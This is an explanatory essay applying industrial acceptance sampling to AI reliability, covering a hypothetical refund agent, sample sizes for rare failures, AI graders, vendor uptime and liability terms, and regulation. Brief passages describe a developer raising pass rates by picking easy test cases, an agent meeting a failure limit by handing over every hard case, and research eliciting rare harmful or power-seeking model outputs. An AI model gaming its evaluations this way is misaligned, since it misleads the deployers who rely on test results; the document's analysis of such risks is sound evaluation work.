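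Doubling the factory's penalty to $20,000 leaves the rate of careless orders at 5 percent, because the importer responds by inspecting half as often. The benefit of the higher penalty is lower inspection costs. A small warranty, under which the factory pays 20 percent of the importer's loss, raises the rate to about 6 percent because the importer has less at stake and inspects less. Once the factory's share is above 25 percent, a careless order costs it more than $3,000, so it works carefully even without inspection.

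The importer can also avoid the mixed equilibrium by committing to inspect. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, who surveyed inspection games in 2002, call this inspector leadership. An inspector who can announce an inspection rate and stick to it deters violations that an uncommitted inspector would have to tolerate. The importer can make this commitment by contracting an inspection company to check every order, provided it doesn't waive the inspection when it is in a hurry.

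Later work added the sampling plan to such models. In *Acceptance Sampling, Imperfect Production, and the Optimality of Zero Defects* (1997), Starbird considered a supplier that pays a fixed amount for each defective unit it passes on, and derived the conditions under which making no defects is its cheapest policy. In *Penalties, Rewards, and Inspection* (2001), he found that the reward or penalty needed to get the buyer's target quality depends on how the buyer inspects, and that a reward can replace a penalty under sampling inspection. In 2007, Tapiero studied the producer's and consumer's risks in supply chains with and without cooperation. The importer and the factory therefore have reason to negotiate the AQL, the sample size and the payments for defects together, because changing one alters the effect of the others.

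### Whether an AQL licenses defects

W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese managers after the Second World War, rejected this kind of bargaining. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), he told managers to stop depending on inspection for quality and stop choosing suppliers on price alone. He thought a buyer who allows for defects in its sampling plan ensures that some customers will get them. He wanted buyers to have a long relationship with one supplier that kept improving its process.

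In a note to the definition of the AQL in the 1999 edition, ISO answers that naming an AQL does not suggest that it is a desirable level of quality, and that a supplier whose average is not consistently better runs a high risk of tightened inspection. The note describes the standard's purpose fairly, but its second claim does not hold for the kettle plan. A factory at exactly 2.5 percent has so few orders refused that it would rarely trigger the tightening. Its incentive to do better comes instead from its costs and from any payment for defects. So Deming was right that a factory can settle at its AQL. The two factories above show that it need not, since one chooses to do better than its AQL and the other does worse.

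Some quality specialists accept sampling but want the acceptance number to be zero. Nicholas Squeglia published a well-known set of such plans, designed to give the buyer about the same protection as the military tables with less testing. In 1996 the US Department of Defense also issued a new standard, MIL-STD-1916, whose plans for counting defectives accept a lot only if the sample has none. The appeal is partly psychological, because an inspector who passes an order after finding a dead kettle seems to be telling the factory that such defects are acceptable.

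A plan that allows no defectives needs a sample of only 30, instead of the ordinary kettle plan's 200, to keep the importer's risk of accepting an order that is 7.6 percent defective at 10 percent. But it is harder on the seller, because it refuses 53 percent of orders that are exactly at the AQL. To pass 95 percent of the time, the factory would have to cut its defect rate from 3.1 percent to about 0.17 percent. If it can do that cheaply, the plan reduces testing and improves quality. Otherwise, the factory will raise its price or decline the order.

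Deming proposed deciding by cost instead. If inspecting one item costs k1 and letting a defective one through costs k2, the buyer should inspect nothing when the share of defectives is below k1/k2 and everything when it is above. If testing a kettle costs $1 and a missed defect costs $30, the break-even rate is 1/30, or 3.3 percent. Checking all 5,000 kettles would cost $5,000. That would prevent $3,750 in losses if 2.5 percent were defective, and $7,500 if 5 percent were.

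The rule never calls for sampling, because Deming assumed a stable process in which every item has the same chance of being defective. A buyer who already knows the average defect rate then learns nothing more about the remaining cartons by counting the bad kettles in a sample. Sampling is useful to an importer with a new supplier, who doesn't know the average and whose orders may vary a lot in quality. That importer can still use Deming's rule to decide which defect rates are worth catching. For a defect that could kill someone, k2 is so large that the rule requires testing every kettle.

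### Setting the terms for the refund agent

The shop and the developer of the refund agent could derive the percentages from their costs. Suppose the agent saves the shop $200,000 a month in staff time, and each wrong decision that the staff would have got right costs the shop $40. Then 5,000 such decisions a month would cancel the saving. That is 5 percent of 100,000 requests, which gives the shop a reason to name 5 percent as the bad level. The good level depends on the developer, which knows roughly what failure rate it can reach and at what expense. If the good level is 2.5 percent, the two sides could use the earlier plan of 500 decisions with 18 failures allowed, with risks of about 5 percent for the developer and 9 percent for the shop.

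They can then decide whether to share those risks or pay to reduce them. If a reviewer costs $3 per decision, testing 500 decisions costs $1,500. Testing about 1,240, with 44 failures allowed, would cut both risks to about 1 percent and cost about $2,200 more. An agent with a 7 percent failure rate would cost the shop $80,000 a month, and the developer would lose a customer if a good agent were rejected, so the larger sample looks worth the money for both. If the contract gave only an AQL, neither side would have reason to make this comparison.

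The incentives carry over less well. A factory that loses an order is left with 5,000 kettles, while a developer that one shop turns away can sell the same AI to everyone else. This makes R in the seller's model small compared with the cost of improving the AI, so the developer has little incentive to improve it unless the deployer is very large or many deployers insist on the same terms. The developer is also more likely than a kettle factory to dictate the contract. If it picks the test cases, it can raise P more cheaply by choosing easy ones than by lowering its failure rate.

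A payment for each wrong decision would restore some of that pressure, because it would apply to every request after release and wouldn't depend on the threat of refusal. The shop and the developer would need to agree on which decisions were wrong, and the games above suggest that a token payment could make matters worse if it led the shop to stop checking.

The shop can use Deming's rule to decide how much to check. If a review costs $3 and a mistake costs $40, checking every decision saves money only if the agent is wrong more than 7.5 percent of the time. For refunds where a mistake costs $600, that threshold falls to 0.5 percent. An agent that just meets the agreed 2.5 percent error rate could then decide the small refunds alone, while a person checks every large one.

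## What counts as a lot, an item and a defect in an AI model

The importer tests 200 kettles because each kettle could have its own fault. Two copies of an AI model with the same settings have the same faults, so testing 200 copies would be like testing one kettle 200 times. But an AI refund agent can decide one customer's request correctly and the next one wrongly, so the item has to be a request the agent has handled.

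### What belongs in one lot

The kettles in a lot should be made under the same conditions. For an AI service, the equivalent is using one version of the model with the same instructions, tools and settings.

A model's settings can substantially change its failure rate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested leading AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, varying how much the models reasoned before answering. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon failed on 4.4 percent of single tries at high effort and 9.1 percent at low effort, while Gemini 4 Neon failed on about 3 percent at either setting. If the developer tests a model at high effort and the deployer runs it at low effort to save money, the test may greatly understate the failure rate in use.

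The definition of a lot must also include a use distribution and a period, because the mix of requests changes over time. A shop gets more returned gifts, often without receipts, in January than in June. For the refund agent, a lot might be all the refund requests that one shop receives in March, decided by one version of the agent at one setting under one version of the refund policy. Before release, the parties can test only a stand-in for that lot, because the decisions don't exist yet. At the end of March, the shop can draw a random sample of the decisions from its records, as the inspector does from the cartons.

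Under ISO's 2026 edition, users apply the scheme separately to each production process. By that rule, a developer that rewrites the agent's instructions starts a new series, even if the underlying model is the same.

### One agent in three shops

Suppose the developer sells the refund agent to a bookshop, a clothes shop and a furniture shop. It decides plain requests wrongly 1 percent of the time, requests with a photo of damage 6 percent of the time, and requests about orders with several items and a discount 10 percent of the time. The agent is the same in all three shops, but their customers send different mixes of requests:

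| | Plain requests | Photo of damage | Several items and a discount | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshop | 90% | 6% | 4% | 1.7% |
| Clothes shop | 78% | 12% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Furniture shop | 40% | 45% | 15% | 4.6% |

If a developer published a 2.5 percent error rate measured on the clothes shop's requests, the figure would be accurate, but the furniture shop would get errors nearly twice as often. Under the earlier plan of 500 decisions with 18 failures allowed, the agent would pass 95 percent of the time on the clothes shop's requests and about 17 percent on the furniture shop's.

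These rates are invented, but large differences between kinds of request are normal. Kelly and colleagues attributed 73 percent of wrong answers to errors in reading images, a particular risk for a shop whose customers send photos. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) states the general point in its title. It describes the operational profile of an AI service, meaning the conditions under which people use it, as a changing distribution over users, intents, languages, histories and serving conditions.

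Even a very large test can omit the kinds of request a deployer receives. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests forecasts of misbehaviour rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 series using about 1.3 million real conversations. The study excluded conversations with file attachments for technical reasons, and the paper states that its estimates best represent the remaining traffic. The furniture shop could therefore learn little from them about how a model handles requests with damage photos.

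A developer can still help all three shops by publishing a failure rate for each kind of request. Each shop can then weight the rates by its own mix, as the table does. This takes more testing, since each kind needs its own sample. It also fails if the kinds are too broad, because a photo of a scratched table, for example, may be much harder to judge than a photo of a torn book cover.

### Defining a failure and its severity

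An inspector can judge a kettle by whether it boils a litre in the stated time. The refund agent's decisions can be judged against the written refund policy in the same way, and ISO's distinction between a nonconformity and a defect still applies. An agent that follows a badly written policy to the letter conforms, even though the shop may lose customers. If the policy has gaps, two honest reviewers will disagree about some decisions, so the parties should fill the gaps before the test.

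They also have to agree on what to count. If an agent makes one mistake in every ten-message conversation, its failure rate is 10 percent per message and 100 percent per conversation. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* treats a failure probability, an event rate and an expected severity as separate assessment targets. For refunds, the decision is the sensible unit because the shop pays for each wrong one. ISO's rule for mistakes with a shared cause also works here. If one condition in an item is likely to cause several nonconformities, the inspector counts the item once. An agent that misreads a purchase date and then gives the customer three wrong explanations therefore counts as one failure.

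Sometimes the agent gives no answer. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures; Claude Opus 5.5 gave wrong answers on 7.1 percent of runs and refused on another 1.6 percent. If a shop prefers an agent that passes hard cases to a person, a handover should not count as a failure. But the contract would then need a separate limit on handovers, or the developer could meet the failure limit with an agent that hands over every hard case.

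The three severity classes carry over fairly easily:

| Class | Refund agent's failure | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Sends money to a stranger's account or reveals another customer's address | Check every case |
| Major | Grants or refuses a refund against the policy | Random sample with an agreed limit |
| Minor | Decides correctly but gives the wrong reason | Random sample with a looser limit |

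For critical classes, ISO lets the responsible authority require inspection of every item. This can be easier with software than with physical goods, because a simple program can compare the payee's account with the order before each refund goes out. Such a program can't catch failures that only a person would recognise, such as a message that hints at another customer's purchase. The parties have to rely on sampling for those, and rare failures need very large samples.

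### One try or every try

A kettle with a dead element fails every time, but an AI model may get the same request right once and wrong the next time, because its output is partly random. The parties therefore have to decide whether one correct answer is enough.

Kelly and colleagues designed their benchmark to show the difference. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants, and they ran each question six times on each model. The best five models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. On the stricter measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly in four runs each, or 16 times out of 16. Those five models averaged 85.8 percent on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

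Much of the drop comes from requiring all 16 runs to be right. If each run failed independently at the five models' average rate of about 3 percent, all 16 would be right only 60 percent of the time. The models did better than that because many of their failures were concentrated on some questions. Across all 18 models in the main comparison, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from questions that it got right in some runs and wrong in others.

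The results do not show how often these models fail in ordinary use. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had failed, so the benchmark overrepresents weak spots. The questions were also not trivial for people, who answered 91 percent of the tested ones correctly without tools.

For the refund agent, the single-try rate is the right starting point, because most customers ask once and the shop pays for that one decision. But it understates the risk if customers can ask again. Suppose the agent wrongly grants 3 percent of requests from customers who aren't entitled to a refund. If each try is independent, a customer who asks four times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.97^4, or 11 percent. The contract could cover this by defining the item as a customer's whole case, including repeat requests. Consistency also matters when one job has many steps. An agent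 that gets each of 20 steps right 99 percent of the time, independently, finishes only 82 percent of its jobs without a mistake.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

A shop might accept 2.5 percent of wrong decisions but want fewer than one in 1,000 to reveal personal data. Suppose it will accept the agent only if no such failure appears in n tests. An agent with a true failure rate p passes with probability (1 − p)^n. If the shop wants a consumer's risk of at most 5 percent at the bad level, its limiting quality, it needs:

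n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

This comes to roughly 3/p, so each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes ten times as many tests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, none failing | True rate at which the agent passes 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.017% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.0017% |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 0.00017% |

The last column shows the problem for the developer, who needs an agent that fails only about once in 58,000 requests to be fairly sure of passing a test for 0.1 percent. An agent that fails once in 2,000 requests, half the failure rate the shop allows, would be refused 78 percent of the time.

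Allowing some failures makes the test fairer but longer. With ten failures allowed, the parties need about 17,000 tests to rule out a failure rate of 0.1 percent at the same risk, and an agent with a true rate of about 0.036 percent would pass 95 percent of the time. At $3 a review, the cost rises from about $9,000 to $51,000. Ruling out 0.01 percent with no failures allowed would cost about $90,000, which might be reasonable for a developer with hundreds of customers but absurd for one shop.

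These calculations assume that each test is an independent draw from the shop's requests. Several methods reduce the number of tests by testing more heavily where failures are likely. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used a second model that needed little compute to choose which cases to label. They gave each case a known probability of selection, then weighted the results to correct the bias that uneven selection would otherwise have caused. The squared error of the estimate typically fell by 25 to 50 percent, about the same improvement as labelling 1.3 to 2 times as many random cases. The experiments covered text classification with fairly small models, and the method did badly on one dataset with many wrong labels.

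For rare failures, the number of runs needed can fall much further. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns which inputs tend to cause failures, samples more of them and corrects for the oversampling afterwards. It estimates error rates of 0.1 to 0.01 percent with a relative standard error of about 1 percent. Plain sampling would need about ten million runs to match that precision at an error rate of 0.1 percent. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) holds the request fixed and estimates how often the model gives a harmful answer. The researchers sample from deliberately unsafe versions of the model, which give harmful answers more often, and reweight the results. They can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But a result for one request is weak evidence about a shop's 100,000 requests a month, and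 the reweighting needs information about the model that a deployer may not have.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare behaviour using only the model's answers. They generate prompts from random numbers, keep those with the worst results, search near them for worse ones, and repeat. If each stage keeps one prompt in ten, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 1,000. They used this method to find prompts that made models write far too much or repeat themselves, with as few as 200 evaluations. The probability depends on how they generated the prompts, and they say that readers should not take it as an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment, which is the estimate a contract needs.

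### Forecasting from small tests

The other way to deal with failures too rare to find in testing is to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, starts from the fact that a passed test also contains information about how likely the model was to fail. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, a single try will almost certainly look safe, but the request has a 0.1 percent chance of getting a harmful answer. The paper calls this chance the elicitation probability.

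The researchers first estimate the elicitation probability p of each test request, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability of a particular answer from the model. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Then they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least that high. They extend the line to forecast the score that one request in 100,000 will exceed, even if the test had only 1,000 requests.

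From such forecasts they can also estimate the chance of at least one failure among n requests:

1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each request looks safe on its own. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 50,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one is 86 percent.

The forecasts did fairly well. In tests of whether models would give instructions for making dangerous substances, the researchers used 900 requests to predict how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72 percent were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers also predicted fairly accurately how likely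 models were to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

Jones and colleagues list the limits of their forecasts. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, and the test requests came from the same distribution as the deployment requests. The forecasts also depend on ten data points, so another test set could give a noticeably different line.

A later test was less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real users' prompts labelled toxic in a dataset, and scored the chance that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One reason such forecasts fail is that deployment can include rare kinds of input that the test lacks. If the test set has no product recalls, we can't predict how the refund agent will handle one from a line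 through its scores on ordinary requests.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, a password game and a grid with traps, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. It also worked on the toxic prompts, though with smaller gains. Nobody seems to have tried it on a commercial product.

The present forecasts are too imprecise for a contract. A tenfold error is the difference between a failure rate of 0.1 percent and one of 0.01 percent, and no buyer would accept goods on a measurement that imprecise. Much of this work also concerns the worst request, while an agreed failure rate is an average over all requests. A developer can use the forecasts to decide which problems to investigate before release, but the shop would do better to ask for the larger sample.

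### When test cases resemble each other

The figure of 2,995 tests assumes that the cases are independent. ISO makes the same assumption for some of its tables, which treat nonconformities as occurring "randomly and with statistical independence". A tester can easily violate this assumption by writing 300 refund requests and producing ten versions of each with different names and amounts. If the agent misunderstands one of the 300 requests, it will probably fail several of the ten versions. If it understands the request, the other nine versions add little information.

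Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the loss. For n cases in groups of m, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the effective number of independent cases is:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

At ρ = 0 the cases are independent, and at ρ = 1 each group passes or fails together. With 3,000 cases in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the test gives as much information as about 545 independent cases. If none fails, the shop can rule out failure rates above about 0.55 percent at the usual 5 percent risk, rather than above 0.1 percent as it had thought. To reach 0.1 percent with groups of ten, it would need about 16,500 cases. It would need fewer if it wrote more original requests and fewer versions of each.

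The correlation in practice may be lower. Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 within the four-question families in *Humanity's First Exam* for the best twelve models. By the formula, their 544 questions are equivalent to between 340 and 430 independent ones. But the variants differ in layout and detail as well as wording, and small changes could make one much harder. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused few failures. Results on near-copies with only the customer's name changed would probably be more strongly correlated. A tester can estimate the correlation from the test results and report the effective sample size with the raw one.

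### Graders that make mistakes

A person who looks at a kettle can usually tell whether it boils. Judging thousands of refund decisions is slower, so developers often use another AI model as the grader. Suppose it catches 90 percent of wrong decisions and also flags 2 percent of correct ones. If the true failure rate is 1 percent, the measured rate will be:

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.9 percent

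More than two-thirds of the flagged decisions are actually correct. The shop's plan checks 500 decisions and allows 18 failures. With this grader, the shop would refuse an agent with a true failure rate of 2.5 percent about 70 percent of the time, although the developer had agreed to a 5 percent risk of refusal. A lenient grader makes the shop accept agents it should refuse. If the grader misses 40 percent of the wrong decisions and never flags a correct one, an agent with a 5 percent failure rate appears to have a 3 percent rate, and the shop accepts it 82 percent of the time instead of 9 percent.

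Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that medical statisticians have used since the 1970s. In terms of failures, it is:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) recovers the original 1 percent. The tester estimates the two rates in the formula by having people label a separate set of answers. The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in those estimates as well as in the test.

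At low failure rates, that uncertainty becomes the main problem. If people label 200 correct decisions to estimate the 2 percent false-alarm rate, the corrected failure rate has a standard error of at least 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the 1 percent failure rate the parties want to measure. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 25,000 labelled decisions. People could get the same precision by grading a random sample of about 10,000 of the agent's decisions themselves. The correction is therefore better suited to comparing models that fail often than to showing that a model rarely fails.

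When failures are rare, it is better to have the AI grader flag cases and a person check every flag. In the test with 2,995 cases, the grader above would raise about 60 false alarms, which a person could check in an afternoon. Checking flags doesn't recover the failures that the grader misses. If it catches 90 percent of them, the parties can compensate by raising the sample to about 3,330, but someone has to establish the 90 percent on known failures of the same kind. Kelly and colleagues had another AI model audit the answers that their grader had failed, and the audit found only about 3 percent of the wrong-answer runs questionable. That suggests the grader raised few false alarms, but an audit of failed answers can't reveal wrong answers that the grader passed.

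*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that reports give the grader's error rates with confidence intervals, and warns against using the same calibration for different models without justification. A grader that is good at spotting one agent's mistakes may be worse at spotting another's, for example because the second agent writes more persuasive explanations. Inspectors of physical goods also make mistakes, and the 2026 edition of ISO's standard has a clause on inspection errors.

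### Batches of labels and code

Some people in AI already use or propose acceptance sampling for work that arrives in batches. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the labels that people attach to text and images to train and test AI models. An expert checks a random sample from each batch of labels, and the project accepts the batch or sends it back for correction. The researchers, at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Apple, also published software that calculates the sampling plans.

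Their procedure starts from the same four numbers that the importer and factory can negotiate. It tries an acceptance number of zero, checks whether any sample size satisfies both risks, and raises the number by one until it finds the smallest sample that does. Acceptance sampling needed up to 50 percent fewer checks than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval, for similar guarantees, because the project only has to decide whether the batch is good enough. Double sampling can reduce the number of checks further.

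Klie and colleagues also show how to choose the item so that errors are roughly independent. When labellers mark names in a text, the checker should sample whole sentences or larger units, because a mistake about one name often leads to a mistake about the next. When they mark objects in pictures, the item should preferably be the whole image. A shop could do the same by sampling whole customer cases instead of single messages.

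The engineering blog post *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (tianpan.co) proposes acceptance sampling for AI agents that write code. It cites a study of popular open-source projects in which 61 percent of the agents' proposed changes had no recorded review. Under the proposal, a lot is one kind of output from one workflow, such as a week's routine software updates or a day's 500 summaries of customer messages. Mixing workflows in a lot would hide a bad one among good ones. If too many sampled changes have faults, people review the whole lot. The post reports no trial of the method.

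Its example limits are 4 percent for cosmetic problems in documentation and 0.1 percent for wrong refund decisions. The second shows how misleading an AQL can be for rare failures. For a month's 100,000 refund decisions, the ordinary table at level II gives a sample of 500 and allows one failure. A month with almost 0.8 percent wrong decisions, or nearly 800, would still pass one time in ten by the formula for the OC curve, although the stated limit suggests 100. A shop that needs 0.1 percent should write that down as the bad level and run the thousands of tests it takes.

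Both uses resemble the kettle order more than a release test does. The labels and the code exist before anyone accepts them, the checker can draw from the whole batch, and a bad batch can go back. The shop has those advantages only if it holds the agent's decisions until someone has checked the sample, and customers may not want to wait that long for a refund.

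## What AI developers and deployers agree about errors today

The shop could ask the developer of its refund agent for a contract with an agreed failure rate, but the big AI companies' standard terms don't include one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish numerical targets for how often their models are available and, in some cases, how fast they respond. They leave customers to find out how often the responses are wrong.

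### Promises about uptime

A service-level agreement (SLA) sets measurable targets for a service and the compensation for missing them. In its *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, Google promises that its AI models will be available for 99.5 percent of each month, or 95 percent for some models. In a 30-day month, 99.5 percent allows 3.6 hours of downtime.

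This agreement has several parts of an AQL clause. It defines a failure as a request that gets an error code from Google's server. It also sets a limit of 99.5 percent availability and a remedy if availability falls below that, which is a credit of 10 percent of the customer's monthly bill, rising to 50 percent if availability falls below 95 percent. The customer must claim the credit within 30 days and supply logs that show the downtime, and it has no other remedy for a missed target.

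The definition of downtime favors the seller. Google counts a period as downtime only if more than 5 percent of valid requests get a server error for at least five minutes in a row. A service that failed on a steady 4 percent of requests would have perfect uptime. The shop could get no answer to 4,000 of its 100,000 monthly refund requests and still receive no credit. A wrong refund decision doesn't count as an error, because the server delivered it successfully.

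A table in OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, a page about a faster and more expensive service, lists guarantees for uptime and speed but has no column for accuracy. The uptime guarantee is 99.9 percent, or at most 43 minutes of downtime a month, for every model, including GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 and older models also have a guaranteed speed 99 percent of the time, such as more than 80 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for GPT-5.6 Sol.

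Customers have had trouble checking even the speed. In *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a thread on OpenAI's forum that uses an earlier name for the service, a customer complained that neither the responses nor the usage dashboard showed the speed. An OpenAI employee replied that only some types of contract include a speed guarantee.

Anthropic offers new customers only "best-effort availability" on its standard tier and no longer sells the tier that targeted 99.5 percent uptime, according to its *Service tiers*. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) cites Anthropic's own uptime figure of about 99.05 percent for the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption.

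Uptime is much easier to agree on than accuracy. Software can detect a server error without interpreting the request, so the parties can count every failure instead of sampling. For refund decisions, someone has to compare each answer with the policy, which is why the shop would need a sampling plan.

### Who answers for a wrong answer

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the customer to evaluate whether the model's output suits its purpose, including where a person should review it. Anthropic does not warrant that the output is accurate, complete or free of errors. OpenAI's services agreement had similar terms in its May 2025 version. The customer was "solely responsible" for evaluating accuracy, and OpenAI declined to guarantee that it would correct defects. *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026), a record by ConductAtlas, a company that tracks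 terms of service, shows the same disclaimer still in place in July 2026.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) make the customer responsible for choosing the right safety settings and "factuality tools". For services that act as agents, they also make the customer solely responsible for what the agent does. If the shop built its refund agent on such a service, it would bear the cost of the wrong refunds itself.

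These disclaimers are also common outside AI. ConductAtlas found clauses of this type on 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks, including Netflix. AI companies seem to have adopted the practice from the software industry, though the consequences differ. Ordinary software usually does the same thing each time, so customers can learn most of what they need to know by trying it, whereas a few trials of an AI model reveal little about its failure rate.

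Large buyers get similar terms. Versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts that a reseller offers to US federal agencies also make the customer responsible for evaluating the output.

OpenAI warrants that its services will conform "in all material respects with the Documentation". If the documentation gave a failure rate for a stated task, a customer could argue that the rate was part of the warranty. That may be one reason for a developer to publish test results elsewhere.

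Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms also generally cap each side's liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Suppose each refund decision takes 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. At OpenAI's Fast mode prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens, a decision costs about 9 cents and the shop's monthly bill is $8,800. The cap would be about $106,000. At the earlier figure of $40 per mistake, a 2.5 percent failure rate costs the shop $100,000 every month.

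Developers accept more responsibility for output that infringes copyright or other intellectual property. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against claims of such infringement, and it exempts this promise from the liability cap. The promise excludes claims that arise from the customer's inputs or from changes the customer made. So a developer can make a promise about output without controlling every prompt, as long as the contract defines which cases it covers.

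### Payment per case, and insurance

A customer can ask for different terms. Anthropic's contract allows amendments that both sides sign, and OpenAI says some enterprise agreements give credits for missed speed targets. No AI contract with a complete AQL-style clause appears to be public, but companies rarely publish such contracts, so some large customers may have negotiated one.

Companies that sell finished AI agents, rather than access to a model, have moved closer to promising results. In 2025 Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charged $0.99 for each case that its AI agent Fin resolved and nothing for a case that it passed to a person. Resolved cases included those in which the customer left without asking for more help. If Fin wrongly told a customer that a coat was too old to return, and the customer gave up, the case could therefore count as resolved.

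For the refund shop, this pricing would give the seller some reason to resolve more cases but little reason to resolve them correctly. Even if the seller lost its 99 cents for every wrong decision, it would bear only 2.5 percent of the shop's $40 loss. In the inspection game between the importer and the factory, the factory worked carefully without inspection only when it bore more than 25 percent of the importer's loss.

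Insurers offer something closer to a guarantee. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover to AI companies that promise their customers a certain level of performance. If the AI falls short, the insurer bears the cost. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. In an example given by the Financial Times, the policy could pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent.

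The trigger in that example is a fall from a tested starting point, so the policy protects the customer more against deterioration than against a model that was poor from the start. The insurer also needs a sampling plan. Suppose a policy pays $50,000 whenever more than 18 of 500 randomly chosen refund decisions are wrong. An agent with a failure rate of 2.5 percent would exceed that limit by chance about 5 percent of the time. The insurer would have to charge around $2,500 per test to cover those chance payouts, and more to cover bad agents.

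### What the law and public buyers require

The EU AI Act will soon require developers of high-risk AI systems to state how accurate those systems are. Under Article 15, the systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and developers must declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to include the accuracy that the developer tested and that users can expect, any known circumstances that could change it, and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. Article 9 requires developers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand.

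These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. The date for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery is now 2 August 2028, according to VdA, a Portuguese law firm. An ordinary shop's refund agent is not on the high-risk list, so its developer would not have to declare anything.

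The Act leaves the most important choices to the developer. It sets no maximum failure rate, sample size or limit on either side's risk, and for most of these systems the developer assesses its own compliance. The declared accuracy resembles ISO's "declared quality level", a defect rate that the supplier states and others may test. But to test the declared accuracy, a buyer has to know which mix of requests the developer used.

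Public buyers in the EU can use voluntary model contract clauses, which the European Commission's procurement community updated in 2025. The version for high-risk AI obliges the supplier to ensure appropriate accuracy and has an annex for the agreed levels and metrics. The clauses deliberately leave out acceptance, payment and liability, so a buyer that wanted to be able to refuse a system after a failed test would need to include that right in the main contract. The annex would still be a natural place for the good level, the bad level and the sampling plan.

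In the US, the White House budget office issued two memos on federal use and purchase of AI in April 2025. The first requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, in a way that reflects the results they expect in practice, and to monitor it afterward. The second encourages contracts that specify performance instead of methods, include plans for checking quality, and tie payment to quality. A third memo, issued in December 2025, added contract terms that require language models to be truthful and politically neutral. None of the three memos sets a numerical failure rate.

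Federal agencies can use an AQL without a new law. The government's standard clause for commercial purchases already lets it inspect or test what it buys, and the Department of Defense used sampling for decades to decide whether to accept goods. An agency would have to decide what counts as a failure, choose the two quality levels and persuade a developer to accept them.

### Face recognition, where the operator picks the error rate

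Police forces that use face recognition already choose how often it will be wrong. The software compares a passer-by's face with each face on a watchlist and scores each pair for similarity. It alerts an officer if a score is above a threshold set by the force. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people.

The UK's National Physical Laboratory measured this trade-off for the Metropolitan Police in London and for South Wales Police, and published the results in 2023. Volunteers whose photos were on the watchlist walked past the cameras among the public. At a threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89 percent of them. About one passer-by in 6,000 caused a false alert when the watchlist had 10,000 people on it, and about one in 60,000 when it had 1,000.

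The same software at the same threshold would therefore cause about 17 false alerts in a crowd of 100,000 with the long watchlist and about two with the short one. A vendor that promised a false-alert rate would have to specify the watchlist's size, just as the refund agent's developer would have to specify the mix of requests. The laboratory also found that at lower thresholds, the system was more likely to falsely flag Black people than other people.

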